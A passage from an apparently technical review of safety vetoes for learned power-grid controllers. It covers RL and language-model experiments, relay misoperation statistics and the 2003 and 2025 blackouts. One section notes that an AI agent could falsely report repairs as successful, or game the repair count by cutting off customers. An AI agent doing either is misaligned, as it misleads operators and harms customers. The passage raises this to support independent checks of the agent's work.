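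On the large grid, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps, so they can't be ranked by survival. The clearest evidence for the check is that it reduced the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87. But the flat policy peaked at 0.88 without the check, and the version with the check alone peaked higher, at 0.91. Malik describes this last version inconsistently, once as the flat policy with the check and once as random actions with the check. Under either description, comparing it with the unchecked flat policy gives no evidence that the check helped. If the actions were random, the comparison also doesn't show that the check made the flat policy worse.

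Other details make the large-grid result hard to interpret. Malik gives five episodes as the usual sample and does not report how much results varied between them. The paper says the grid has 118 buses but lists 59 lines and 37 loads, which match a standard Grid2Op environment with 36 substations. It does not explain how a neural network with one output for each possible action on a 20-line grid could choose among 59 lines without retraining. The main text describes a wider set of actions, a limit of 100 percent and a search for the nearest safe action, but the appendix gives the narrower design described above. The experiment still demonstrates that a simple veto can delay a blackout, but it is weak evidence that a veto can keep a grid within its limits.

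### Checking the next outage as well

Malik's check tests only the grid's state after the action, so it can approve a layout in which the next line failure would cause a cascade. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, added a test for such failures. They simulated a grid with 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators and 7 batteries. They ran 52 week-long scenarios with 20 random seeds each and used the same scoring scale as the competitions.

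A neural network learned to imitate a "greedy" program, which simulates all 2,030 available switching actions and chooses the one that most reduces the highest line loading. The network was trained on the simulated results of every action, not just the program's first choice, so it could recognise several good options. The controller acts only when a line is above 90 percent of its limit. A fixed program then simulates the actions in the network's order of preference and carries out the first that brings every line below 90 percent. If no action does, the program does nothing.

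The N-1 version takes the neural network's ten highest-ranked actions and simulates each with a different line out of service each time. It chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action would leave an overload after some outage, it ignores the outages and chooses the action that is best for the intact grid. Hassouna and colleagues excluded one line from the simulated outages because earlier work had found that losing it always started a cascade within three steps.

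| Controller | Mean score | Median score | Median steps survived (of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does nothing | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| Greedy simulation, no learning | 37.91 | 37.07 | 1,014 |
| Learned ranking, simulated first | 43.84 | 43.96 | 1,293 |
| Learned ranking with N-1 test | 44.43 | 43.49 | 1,299 |

The greedy program and the learned ranking both simulate an action before carrying it out, and the greedy program tests every action. The learned ranking still performed better, probably because the network had learned which actions tend to remain useful after the next five minutes. Good proposals therefore matter even when an exact one-step check is applied to them.

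The N-1 test added little on this measure, raising the mean score by 0.59 and lowering the median by 0.47. If the 20 runs of each version are independent, the standard deviations of 3.60 and 3.27 give the difference in means a standard error of about 1.1, so chance could easily explain that difference. Hassouna and colleagues reported significance tests against four other controllers but none between these two versions. A different measure, which combines the median for each scenario, improved from 1,479 steps to 1,566.

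N-1 security may still be important despite the small gain in survival, because the score measures blackouts and costs but not the hours when a single failure could endanger the grid. The program also treats N-1 security as a preference, since it can always fall back to an action that fails the test. A strict veto would have blocked those actions, but the experiment does not show whether that would have prevented blackouts or caused more of them. Even the best version lasted a median of only four and a half days out of seven.

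A controller that never acted typically lasted 229 steps, longer than Malik's entire episode, though on a larger grid with different scenarios.

Some N-1 risks can be identified without simulation. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) excludes every layout that would leave a generator or a group of customers connected by a single line. An engineer can verify this rule from a diagram of the substation. The rule prevents a single line failure from directly cutting off those customers, but not from overloading other lines.

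Training can also make a controller more robust to outages. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) rewarded controllers for keeping line loadings low, staying close to the original layout and switching less often. With at most two random outages a day, these controllers lasted almost 40 percent longer than controllers trained on line loading alone. With up to four a day, the gain was 23.86 percent. These gains are useful, but the training provides no limit that an engineer could check before the controller acts.

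### Fixed rules and learned constraints

A fixed rule can also limit how often the learned controller acts. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested this on a benchmark they designed with grid operators. Its episodes last a month, or about 8,000 steps, and its grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations. They trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with and without two simple rules. Under the "idle" rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. The "recovery" rule restores the original layout during those periods, one substation at a time.

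The figures below are for controllers trained with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, that had 50 switching actions to choose from. Each is the share of the month that the grid survived, averaged over five training runs.

| Grid | Learned controller alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
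| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the small grid, a one-line rule turned a mediocre controller into one that almost always completed the month. The rule helped because an idle controller cannot make a bad switch and training can concentrate on emergencies. It helped much less on the larger grids, where survival never exceeded 0.29, or about nine days. Every training run had a 48-hour limit, so longer training might improve these results. Still, the good result on 14 substations did not predict performance on 36, which is a reason for caution about any veto layer tested only on the small grid.

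Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach safety during training, using a version of PPO that penalises the controller for breaking a limit and increases the penalty while violations continue. One set of constraints covered lost load and islands, and the other covered overloaded and disconnected lines. Even on the small grid, the controller failed to meet the limits and did poorly at keeping the grid running. Its overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without constraints, perhaps because the penalties made it hard to learn any useful behaviour.

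Better training methods may reduce this problem. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini repeatedly restarted training from situations where the controller had made unsafe choices. In 50 runs per method on a grid with six substations, this increased rewards and reduced the time lines spent above 95 percent of their limits. Their controllers adjusted generation instead of switching lines. Like the penalties, the method lowers the rate of violations but does not block any particular one.

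Another approach is to learn the check itself. Simulating many actions takes time, so *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the risk of overload after each action. The prediction narrows the list of candidates and steers the controller towards safer ones. The method balanced speed and quality well in three test environments, but specialised methods still did better on the grid with 118 substations. A learned predictor is a reasonable way to decide which actions to simulate, but if it replaced the final check, the controller and the check could both be wrong about an unfamiliar layout.

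### Language models and power-flow programs

Language models can propose grid actions in response to written instructions, but their numbers are not guaranteed to obey the laws of physics. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model interpret requests and choose tools, while requiring that a trusted program calculate every number and that the result pass a separate check before anyone sees it.

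They tested the rule on power-flow calculations with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using 40 randomly altered cases for each of four grids. On the 118-bus grid, the average error per line was between 54 and 99 megawatts when the models calculated the flows themselves, and at most 0.0025 megawatts when they called a power-flow program. The small error is expected because the program also supplied the correct answers for the test. It shows that the models reported the program's numbers reliably, but the test did not measure whether they can choose a good action.

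In a second experiment, a language-model agent tried to repair faulty grids by adjusting generators, switching lines, changing voltages or cutting demand. After each attempt, a power-flow program recalculated the grid's state and reported the remaining violations, and the agent could try again for up to 50 rounds. The baseline was the same kind of model making a single proposal without a simulator. The experiment used 13 scenarios on each of three grids, and a repair counted only if the power-flow equations had a solution with no violations.

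| Grid | Repaired by a single proposal | Repaired by the agent with simulation | Violations before and after the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 to 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 to 67 |
| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 to 162 |

Overall, the agent repaired 17 of the 39 cases and reduced the violations by 52 percent, while single proposals repaired three and reduced them by about 4 percent. The agent had both feedback from the simulator and many more attempts, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Its low success rate on the larger grids is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do.

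The result does show the value of separating the check from the controller. Rojas and colleagues checked each repair by rerunning the power-flow program, so the agent could not succeed just by reporting success. But the count ignored how the agent removed violations, so an agent that removed them all by cutting off customers would have received full credit.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) runs proposals from several language-model agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the grid model, and automatically reverses changes that fail. Reversal is easy in software because the program can restore the saved state. The sandbox no longer offers this protection once a change is made on a real grid, where closing a breaker again would not necessarily undo the effects of opening it, since other lines might have tripped in the meantime.

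### What the simulations leave out

In most of these experiments, the check uses an unusually accurate model of the grid. Grid2Op tests a proposed action using forecasts of demand and generation, so its prediction for the next five minutes can be wrong. But the test normally uses the same lines, impedances and limits as the simulated grid. A real check could have an outdated line rating or the wrong position for a breaker. Grid2Op allows the forecasting model to differ from the simulated grid, so researchers could introduce such errors and measure how many dangerous actions pass the check. Neither Malik nor Hassouna and colleagues did this.

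The simulator also gives the controller a complete and consistent state at every step, whereas on a real grid it would have to use an estimate based on imperfect readings. A more realistic test would corrupt the readings that the controller and the check share.

Delays matter more as the check becomes more thorough. Testing ten actions against 185 line outages, as Hassouna and colleagues did, takes 1,850 simulations per decision. At the speed of California's contingency analysis, checking ten proposals against its full list of contingencies would take 50 minutes, and the forecasts would be out of date by then. Faster computers or a shorter list of proposals could solve this, but the problem doesn't show up in a simulator that pauses while the check runs.

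Grid2Op's trip rule has little in common with a real relay. It responds to thermal overloads that last more than ten minutes or exceed a high threshold. It does not simulate short circuits, stuck breakers or distance relays that trip on heavy load at low voltage as if it were a fault. The simulator therefore cannot penalise a controller for choosing layouts in which the relay settings no longer work. The rule also departs from operating practice. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, rather than waiting for an overloaded line to disconnect.

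Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, used a more detailed simulator, which models overcurrent, distance, differential, voltage and frequency protection on grids with 14, 37 and 39 buses, with real-time hardware in the loop. Their under-frequency scheme sheds 5 percent of the load at 59.3 hertz, 15 percent at 58.9 and 25 percent at 58.3. But they used the simulator to train a neural network that triggers the protection in response to cyberattacks. They verified the network's behaviour mathematically before using it, but the design still gives a learned controller access to the breakers, and a veto layer would need to keep the two separate. The same simulator could instead test whether fixed relays contain the mistakes of a learned dispatcher.

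Rare events are the hardest to test because they require the most simulated time. Malik's hierarchical controller survived all 20 outage episodes, which together cover less than 14 days. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, this result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every four or five days. Hassouna and colleagues' test covers up to 20 years, but it repeats the same 52 weeks with different random seeds. Neither test is long enough to estimate the rate of failures that should occur once in several decades.

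Running more random episodes would help only if the simulator can produce the event being tested. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing each component's failure in turn, or training an adversary to find the failures that a particular controller handles worst. For a veto layer, the adversary could also search for actions that pass the check but prove dangerous in a more detailed simulator.

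## How often protection errs in service

Protection relays have a long record of mistakes in real service, and the simulator experiments could not provide such a record. In North America, companies that own high-voltage equipment must investigate and report misoperations of their protection systems. Sticht (2021) describes the procedure in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*. The owner has 120 days to identify a misoperation and notify any other company whose equipment may have contributed. That company then has at least 60 days to check its own equipment. The owner of the faulty component must plan a correction or explain why it will not make one. The reports go into a NERC database, and in some regions engineers from other companies review them every quarter.

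The definition of a misoperation excludes some errors. It applies to the protection on a line or other piece of equipment as a whole, so if one of two redundant relays fails to respond but the other clears the fault on time, the failure does not count. The definition also excludes wrong trips that happen while technicians are still working on site.

### The misoperation rate

NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by protection system operations. Its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations for 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent. That was down from 6.4 percent in 2020, but about two-fifths of the drop came from an increase in operations.

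| Area | Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| North America | 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| West | 2023 | 4,138 | 196 | 4.7% |
| West | 2024 | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Northeast | 2023 | 1,752 | 145 | 8.3% |
| Northeast | 2024 | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |

In the West, misoperations rose by 9 percent in 2024, but the misoperation rate fell because operations rose faster. In the Northeast, the rate rose because misoperations increased while operations fell. NERC attributes the drop in operations to milder conditions, better tree-trimming or investment in equipment, all of which are good for the grid. It attributes the extra misoperations partly to flooding, repeated errors on equipment that owners had not yet fixed, and one company's new reporting criteria.

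The misoperation rate can rise in calm weather even if the relays are no worse, because fewer faults mean fewer correct operations. Suppose a region's relays operate correctly 940 times in a year and misoperate 60 times, a rate of 6 percent, and half of the misoperations happen when there is no fault. If calm weather then halves the number of faults, there will be 470 correct operations and 45 misoperations, and the rate will rise to 8.7 percent. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports this effect in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, where the rate is higher in autumn and winter because lightning and vegetation cause fewer faults. The number of misoperations is more informative there, and it fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024.

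Later misoperation rates vary by region. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the West, lists 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the rate in Texas rose from 4.6 percent in 2024 to 6.0 percent in 2025. Even so, misoperations contributed to only one of the Texas grid events that NERC's process categorised in 2025.

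These rates combine missed, late and unneeded trips, so none of them is the probability that a relay will fail when a fault occurs. Unneeded trips are by far the largest group.

### False trips and missed trips

WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) classifies 104 misoperations caused by errors in settings, logic or design. In 70 of them, protection tripped unnecessarily during a fault, usually disconnecting healthy equipment along with the faulty equipment. In another 25, it tripped when there was no fault. The rest were four failures to trip and five slow trips. From 2020 to 2024, unnecessary trips of both kinds made up 401 of the 429 misoperations with these causes. Broken relays caused another 30 misoperations in 2024, all of them unnecessary trips.

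WECC attributes the pattern to engineers generally choosing dependability over security when they cannot have both. That is probably most of the explanation, but how errors are discovered must also contribute. An unneeded trip disconnects something, so the owner learns of it immediately. A relay that cannot trip looks healthy until a fault occurs on the equipment it protects, and even then a redundant relay may keep the failure out of the statistics. The count of missed trips therefore understates the number of relays that would fail to trip when needed.

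A missed or slow trip does more harm individually, because the fault lasts longer and remote backup may have to clear it. The West had six such misoperations during faults in the last quarter of 2025, about one for every 200 operations. WECC said this was more than usual and that it would look into the increase, but still rated the quarter's protection performance "green" because the overall misoperation rate was low.

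NERC introduced an impact score in 2024 to account for the severity of misoperations. It runs from about 0.3 to 1 and depends on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the type of error. In one misoperation that year in ReliabilityFirst's region, which scored 0.94, protection failed to disconnect a generator from a 345-kilovolt system during a fault because someone who had worked on the protection had left an error in it. The score improves on a bare count, but it has no term for the condition of the grid. An unneeded trip of a given line scores the same on a quiet night as after three neighbouring lines have gone out of service, when it could start a cascade.

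### Why protection misoperates

Human error and faulty equipment each cause a large share of misoperations. In ReliabilityFirst's region, 39 percent of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 came from errors in settings, logic or design, or from mistakes technicians left behind. Another 44 percent came from equipment, including relays, communication channels, batteries and the circuits that supply measurements. The cause of the other 17 percent was unknown or unclassified. Across North America, human error accounted for 43 percent of misoperations in 2024, and incorrect settings alone for 26 percent.

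Human error caused a larger share of misoperations in the West, 57 percent in 2024. Incorrect settings caused 88 misoperations there, and relay failures caused 30. Misoperations caused by settings had risen 60 percent in a year. WECC suggests that engineers were unfamiliar with new microprocessor relays and that experienced staff had left. All 104 errors in settings, logic and design involved microprocessor relays, but this is weak evidence against the technology because nearly all new installations use it.

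Technicians' mistakes are often simple ones, such as connecting a sensor with its polarity reversed, leaving a test switch open or loading the right settings into the wrong relay. These errors can survive commissioning because a relay has little to do in normal operation.

The exact shares are less reliable than the broad pattern because owners classify their own misoperations. ReliabilityFirst says owners often decline to correct a report after peer review or forget to update it when they find the root cause. It also warns that they rush equipment back into service before diagnosing the problem, so the same misoperation can happen again.

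### Hidden failures

A relay can have a defect for years without operating incorrectly. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a 1990s report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "hidden failure" for a failed component, unsuitable setting or wrong connection that stays undetected until another event exposes it. Each hidden failure has a "region of vulnerability", the part of the grid where a disturbance will trigger it. This region usually covers only neighbouring lines and substations. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems* (2000) lists 33 ways such failures can occur and identifies some of them in real disturbances.

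*The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) gives the example of a distance relay whose zone 2 timer is stuck closed. Faults in zone 1 need no delay, so the relay handles them correctly and nobody notices the defect. When a fault occurs just beyond the end of its own line, the relay trips without waiting, and the grid loses two lines instead of one.

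Relay misoperation during a fault is a serious problem for N-1 security, which prepares the grid for one loss at a time. Suppose a line has six neighbours, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of a relay defect that would trip it when the line faults. A fault on the line then has a 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 percent, chance of taking out at least one healthy line as well. A grid with 100 such faults a year would have about six multiple outages from this cause, far more than if lines failed together only by coincidence. Barnes and colleagues cite an estimate that relay misoperations cause 70 percent of double outages.

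Some designs make their own defects easier to detect. In the blocking scheme described earlier, a relay sends a signal only when it detects a fault outside the protected line, so a dead channel can go unnoticed until the signal is needed. An "unblocking" scheme sends a tone continuously and changes its frequency when the line should trip. If the channel fails, the tone stops and the relay at the other end detects the loss immediately. Similarly, a learned controller that needed a fresh approval for every action would be suspended whenever its check stopped working.

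Digital relays have removed some hidden failures, such as stuck mechanical timers, and can test many of their own circuits. But these self-tests do not cover the whole path from the sensors to the breaker, and they cannot check whether the settings are right. People have to inspect what the tests miss, but Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that maintenance can become the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings.

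Barnes and colleagues also recommend using identical relays, or relays from one manufacturer, for redundancy. This agrees with Schweitzer and colleagues' argument against mixing brands, and it comes from a national laboratory rather than a relay manufacturer. However, Barnes and colleagues do not compare failure rates for single-brand and mixed-brand arrangements.

### Relays in major disturbances

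*Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (Phadke and Thorp, 1996) reported the best-known figure on this subject, that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of the major disturbances NERC recorded from 1984 to 1988. That wording could cover a relay that started a disturbance as well as one that only made it worse. The figure does not mean that relays caused three-quarters of the disturbances, or that better relays would have prevented them. The paper describes a common sequence in which a nearby fault, an overload or a reversal of power flow causes a defective relay to trip falsely.

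Later estimates use different definitions, so they do not form a trend. NERC called protection and related automatic systems a causal factor in nearly 45 percent of the more serious disturbances of 2007, according to a letter reported in Power Magazine's *NERC* article. In 2024, misoperations occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that met NERC's criteria for analysis (57 percent), down from 46 of 70 the year before. Many of these events were much smaller than the disturbances in the 1980s study.

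All these percentages are based on events that went badly enough for someone to analyse them. Faults that a relay clears without further trouble never enter the sample. The 2024 data include roughly 18,000 correct operations, but no one records how many of them prevented a blackout. Engineers can therefore use the statistics to find common errors but not to measure the net benefit of protection, and they could not run a large grid without relays to measure it directly.

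A veto layer's log would have the same gap. It would show how many actions the layer blocked, but not how many of them would have caused harm. Engineers could estimate that number by simulating the blocked actions, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulator.

### When control-room software fails

A check on dispatch orders would depend on software like the programs that now estimate the state of the grid and analyse contingencies. Those programs do fail, though rarely. NERC counted 42 significant failures of control-room systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023. In ten of them, operators lost state estimation or contingency analysis, compared with six the year before. In 27, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None of the 42 led to a loss of generation, lines or customers' supply.

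From 2020 to 2024, the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculated an availability of 99.992 percent, or about 42 minutes of outage a year for each system. If a learned controller issued dispatch orders every five minutes, an average outage would cover about 15 of them. The interruption would be manageable if operators could take over, but letting the controller continue unchecked would be dangerous.

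Software problems were the most common cause of the outages, but some failures had simple causes. In one case, an expired licence for a network connection cut operators off from a system running at another control centre. In another, staff misconfigured the time signal when replacing a failed satellite clock, which disabled all monitoring and control. Modelling of neighbouring grids contributed most to the losses of state estimation and contingency analysis in 2024. Operators had expanded their models to see the effects of distant outages, but the larger models brought in more bad data, so making a check more thorough can also make it less reliable.

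Availability is also weak evidence that the results are correct. In Texas, the grid operator's state estimator found a solution more than 99.98 percent of the time in 2025, while its most important measurements were available only 92.4 percent of the time. An estimator can work around missing data to find a solution, but that solution may be wrong.

### A correct rule with the wrong settings

Suppose an engineer sets an overcurrent relay to trip at 1,000 amperes, but a technician connects the current sensor so that the relay receives half the intended signal. The relay will then trip only at 2,000 amperes, and a fault that draws 1,500 amperes will continue until other protection clears it. Yet the relay's formula is correct, its software passes every self-test, and a proof that it trips whenever the measured current exceeds the setting is still valid.

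The field statistics suggest that incorrect settings deserve at least as much attention as the rule itself. In the West, they caused nearly three times as many misoperations in 2024 as relay failures did, even though the rules are simple and engineers have used them for decades. A veto layer would probably have more settings to get wrong. An N-1 check on a grid with 1,000 lines needs 2,000 normal and emergency limits, as well as the impedances and the contingency list. If one limit in 1,000 were wrong, two would be too strict or too loose. An overly strict limit would show up when the check blocked ordinary orders, but a loose one could remain hidden until the controller proposed an order that should have been blocked.

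WECC's recommendations for relays would apply fairly directly to a veto layer. WECC advises owners to have a second person check the wiring, compare the settings before and after maintenance, and install an alarm that sounds while temporary test settings are active. It also recommends measurements under real load, which can expose a reversed or wrongly scaled sensor. Engineers could regularly send the veto layer orders they know to be unsafe, with the connection to the generators disabled, and confirm that the layer blocks them. They would have to take the test limits from the equipment's own records rather than from the database that the layer uses.

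## Blackouts in which the fixed rules failed or made things worse

Misoperation statistics count each relay error separately, but a large blackout usually involves several errors on a grid that is already weak. Investigators have reconstructed two such blackouts in detail, one in the United States and Canada on August 14, 2003, and one in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. According to their studies, both grids were N-1 secure earlier on the day they collapsed. In both, relays disconnected equipment that had no fault, and automatic load shedding responded to frequency when the main problem was voltage.

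### Ohio, August 2003

The 2003 blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. *The August 2003 Blackout*, a student paper by Kahl and Vasovski based on the official investigation, describes a warm day well within the normal range. FirstEnergy's peak load had grown by 20 percent in four days, and the area had the smallest reserves of reactive power in the region. Four or five capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, were out of service for inspection. FirstEnergy also allowed voltages as low as 90 percent of the rated value. This was the lowest limit of any operator nearby, and a lower limit makes an N-1 check easier to pass without making the grid stronger.

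The monitoring software began to fail before the grid did. At 12:15, the state estimator at MISO, FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, ran into errors because lines in Indiana had gone out of service and nobody had told MISO. Staff shut the estimator down to find the problem, and it was not available again until 16:04. In the meantime, FirstEnergy lost a large generator, Eastlake 5, and could not run an N-1 analysis to find which further losses had become dangerous. At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room also failed. It gave no sign that it had failed, so the screens looked much as they would have on a normal afternoon, and nobody recognised the failure until 14:41.

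The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found it was still N-1 secure. Then a 345-kilovolt line sagged into a tree and tripped, and two more did the same at 15:32 and 15:41. The three lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their rated loads. Their relays worked correctly, because contact with a tree is a real short circuit. The ratings were wrong because they were based on a clearance that overgrown trees had taken up. An N-1 program that used those ratings would have treated a line at 44 percent of its limit as safe.

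Even so, a working program would have shown after the first trip that the grid could not withstand another loss. The rules would have given operators 30 minutes to correct the problem. The second and third lines tripped 26 and 36 minutes after the first, so an operator who took the full 30 minutes would have acted too late to save the second line but before the third tripped. FirstEnergy did not know that it had lost N-1 security and took no effective action for an hour.

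The power from the three lines moved onto smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and sixteen of those failed too. Sammis-Star, another 345-kilovolt line, had to carry more and more of the load. MISO's state estimator started working again at 16:04, and Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57.

### When a heavy load resembles a fault

Sammis-Star had no short circuit when it tripped. Its current was very high and its voltage was low, so the ratio of voltage to current at its distance relay fell inside zone 3, the backup zone. For a line at voltage V that carries apparent power S, this apparent impedance is

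Z = V² / S

The apparent impedance Z = V²/S is in ohms when V is in kilovolts and S is in megavolt-amperes. A 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 megavolt-amperes has an apparent impedance of 345² / 1,000, or 119 ohms. Suppose zone 3 reaches 60 ohms.

| Voltage | Load of 1,000 MVA | Load of 1,500 MVA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 119 ohms | 79 ohms |
| 85 percent | 86 ohms | 57 ohms |

The heavier load and the lower voltage together bring the impedance inside the zone, though neither would alone, and the relay trips the line once its timer runs out. Voltage has such a strong effect because carrying the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. Impedance is voltage divided by current, so both changes reduce it.

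This calculation treats 60 ohms as the relay's reach towards the load. Many distance relays have a circular zone that reaches furthest when the current lags the voltage by about 85 degrees, as is typical in a fault. The current to an ordinary load lags by perhaps 30 degrees. Such a relay with a reach of 60 ohms at 30 degrees reaches about 105 ohms at 85 degrees, which may be what it needs to back up the next line. If reactive power flows increase and the lag grows to 45 degrees, the relay's reach towards the load becomes 80 ohms. A shortage of reactive power therefore both lowers the apparent impedance and lengthens the relay's reach towards the load.

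Metal takes minutes to heat up, so without the relay, operators would have had more time to reduce the flow on Sammis-Star. They might not have used it, given that they had missed the problem for an hour. Kahl and Vasovski list four main causes from the investigation: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its grid, its poor awareness of the situation that day, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. Relay settings are not on the list, but the relays did make the failure spread faster than people could respond. Other 345-kilovolt lines in Ohio tripped about three minutes after Sammis-Star, and between 16:10:36 and 16:12 much of the northeastern grid broke into islands. The Task Force mapped the zone 3 relays that operated that day, along with zone 2 relays that behaved like them.

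Under-frequency load shedding could not help at the start. Kahl and Vasovski report that frequency stayed between 59.94 and 60.06 hertz until the cascade, because supply matched demand across the eastern grid as a whole. One area was short of reactive power, which frequency does not measure. The Task Force estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have brought the line's loading back close to its limit. Someone would have had to order that cut, because no automatic scheme there responded to low voltage. Frequency finally fell in islands that had already separated from the grid, and load shedding saved only some of them.

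The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

### New rules for relay settings

The Task Force's first request was for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Companies had followed NERC's rules voluntarily until Congress made compliance mandatory in 2005.

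The loadability standard that FERC approved in 2010 addresses the Sammis-Star problem. In its basic test, the relay must not trip when the voltage is 85 percent of nominal, the current is 150 percent of the line's four-hour rating, and the current lags the voltage by 30 degrees. For a line with a four-hour rating of 1,000 megavolt-amperes and an impedance of 119 ohms at that load and full voltage, the test impedance is 119 × 0.85 / 1.5, or 67 ohms. The relay's reach at the 30-degree load angle must not exceed that value.

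The 60-ohm relay in the example would pass this test and still trip at 57 ohms. At 85 percent voltage, a load of 1,500 megavolt-amperes requires 176 percent of the rated current, which is more than the standard covers. The rule gives operators time to deal with moderate overloads, but a severe overload and a distant fault can still produce the same measurement. With a shorter reach, the relay may also no longer cover the far end of the next line if the protection there fails, so engineers then need another form of backup.

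In the same order, FERC told NERC to write a standard on power swings. During a swing, generators in different regions speed up and slow down relative to each other, which can briefly produce the low voltage and high current that a distance relay treats as a fault.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

High voltage caused the Iberian cascade, unlike the 2003 one, which began partly because of low voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the panel's final report, describes many interacting factors and calls the event the first of its kind.

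The trade publication Digital Substation wrote that operators' calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure through that morning. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), an article on the panel's earlier factual report, says that the regional coordination centres, which run security studies for several countries, had also found no N-1 violations in their planning studies. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's transmission operator, says that the final report records no N-1 violations in any analysis. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this conclusion, but it is not the only source for the coordination centres' finding.

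It is much less clear what the control room's own contingency analysis showed just before the collapse. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, found nothing about the analysis results in the reports published before the final one. More than a hundred manual switching actions that morning affected voltage. EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace tools that run every five or ten minutes. A fast learned controller could outpace a slow safety check in the same way.

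Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its daily planning studies also assume that every generator meets its obligations to control voltage, but several did not. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, says that several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

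*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a lecture by an engineer at Imperial College London, reports that only ten conventional plants were providing voltage control, mostly in the centre and north. According to EPRI, this was the lowest number of scheduled units in 2025. One generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica carried out security assessments that morning and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Yet in recordings that EPRI reviewed, transmission operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south, a weakness that had not shown up as an N-1 violation.

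A fixed check that accepted this schedule from human planners would also have accepted it from a learned controller.

### How the voltage rose

A transmission line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which changes little, while its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. A line carrying 500 megawatts might produce 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorb the same amount. At 250 megawatts, the current is half as large and the line absorbs only 15 megavars. The surplus of 45 megavars raises the voltage unless something else absorbs it.

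At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate at 0.63 hertz, which Red Eléctrica traced to a solar plant in Badajoz, in southwestern Spain. A second oscillation, at 0.21 hertz, began at 12:19 and involved generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. Operators followed the procedure agreed between Spain and France, reconnecting lines (ten, according to Bialek) and reducing exports. They had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down.

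These measures damped the oscillations, but each raised the voltage. Extra lines and smaller exports reduced the current on each line, and fewer reactors were left to absorb reactive power. To cut exports, Red Eléctrica took the cheapest offers, which came mostly from solar plants in the south. Operators asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start and would not have been ready until 14:00.

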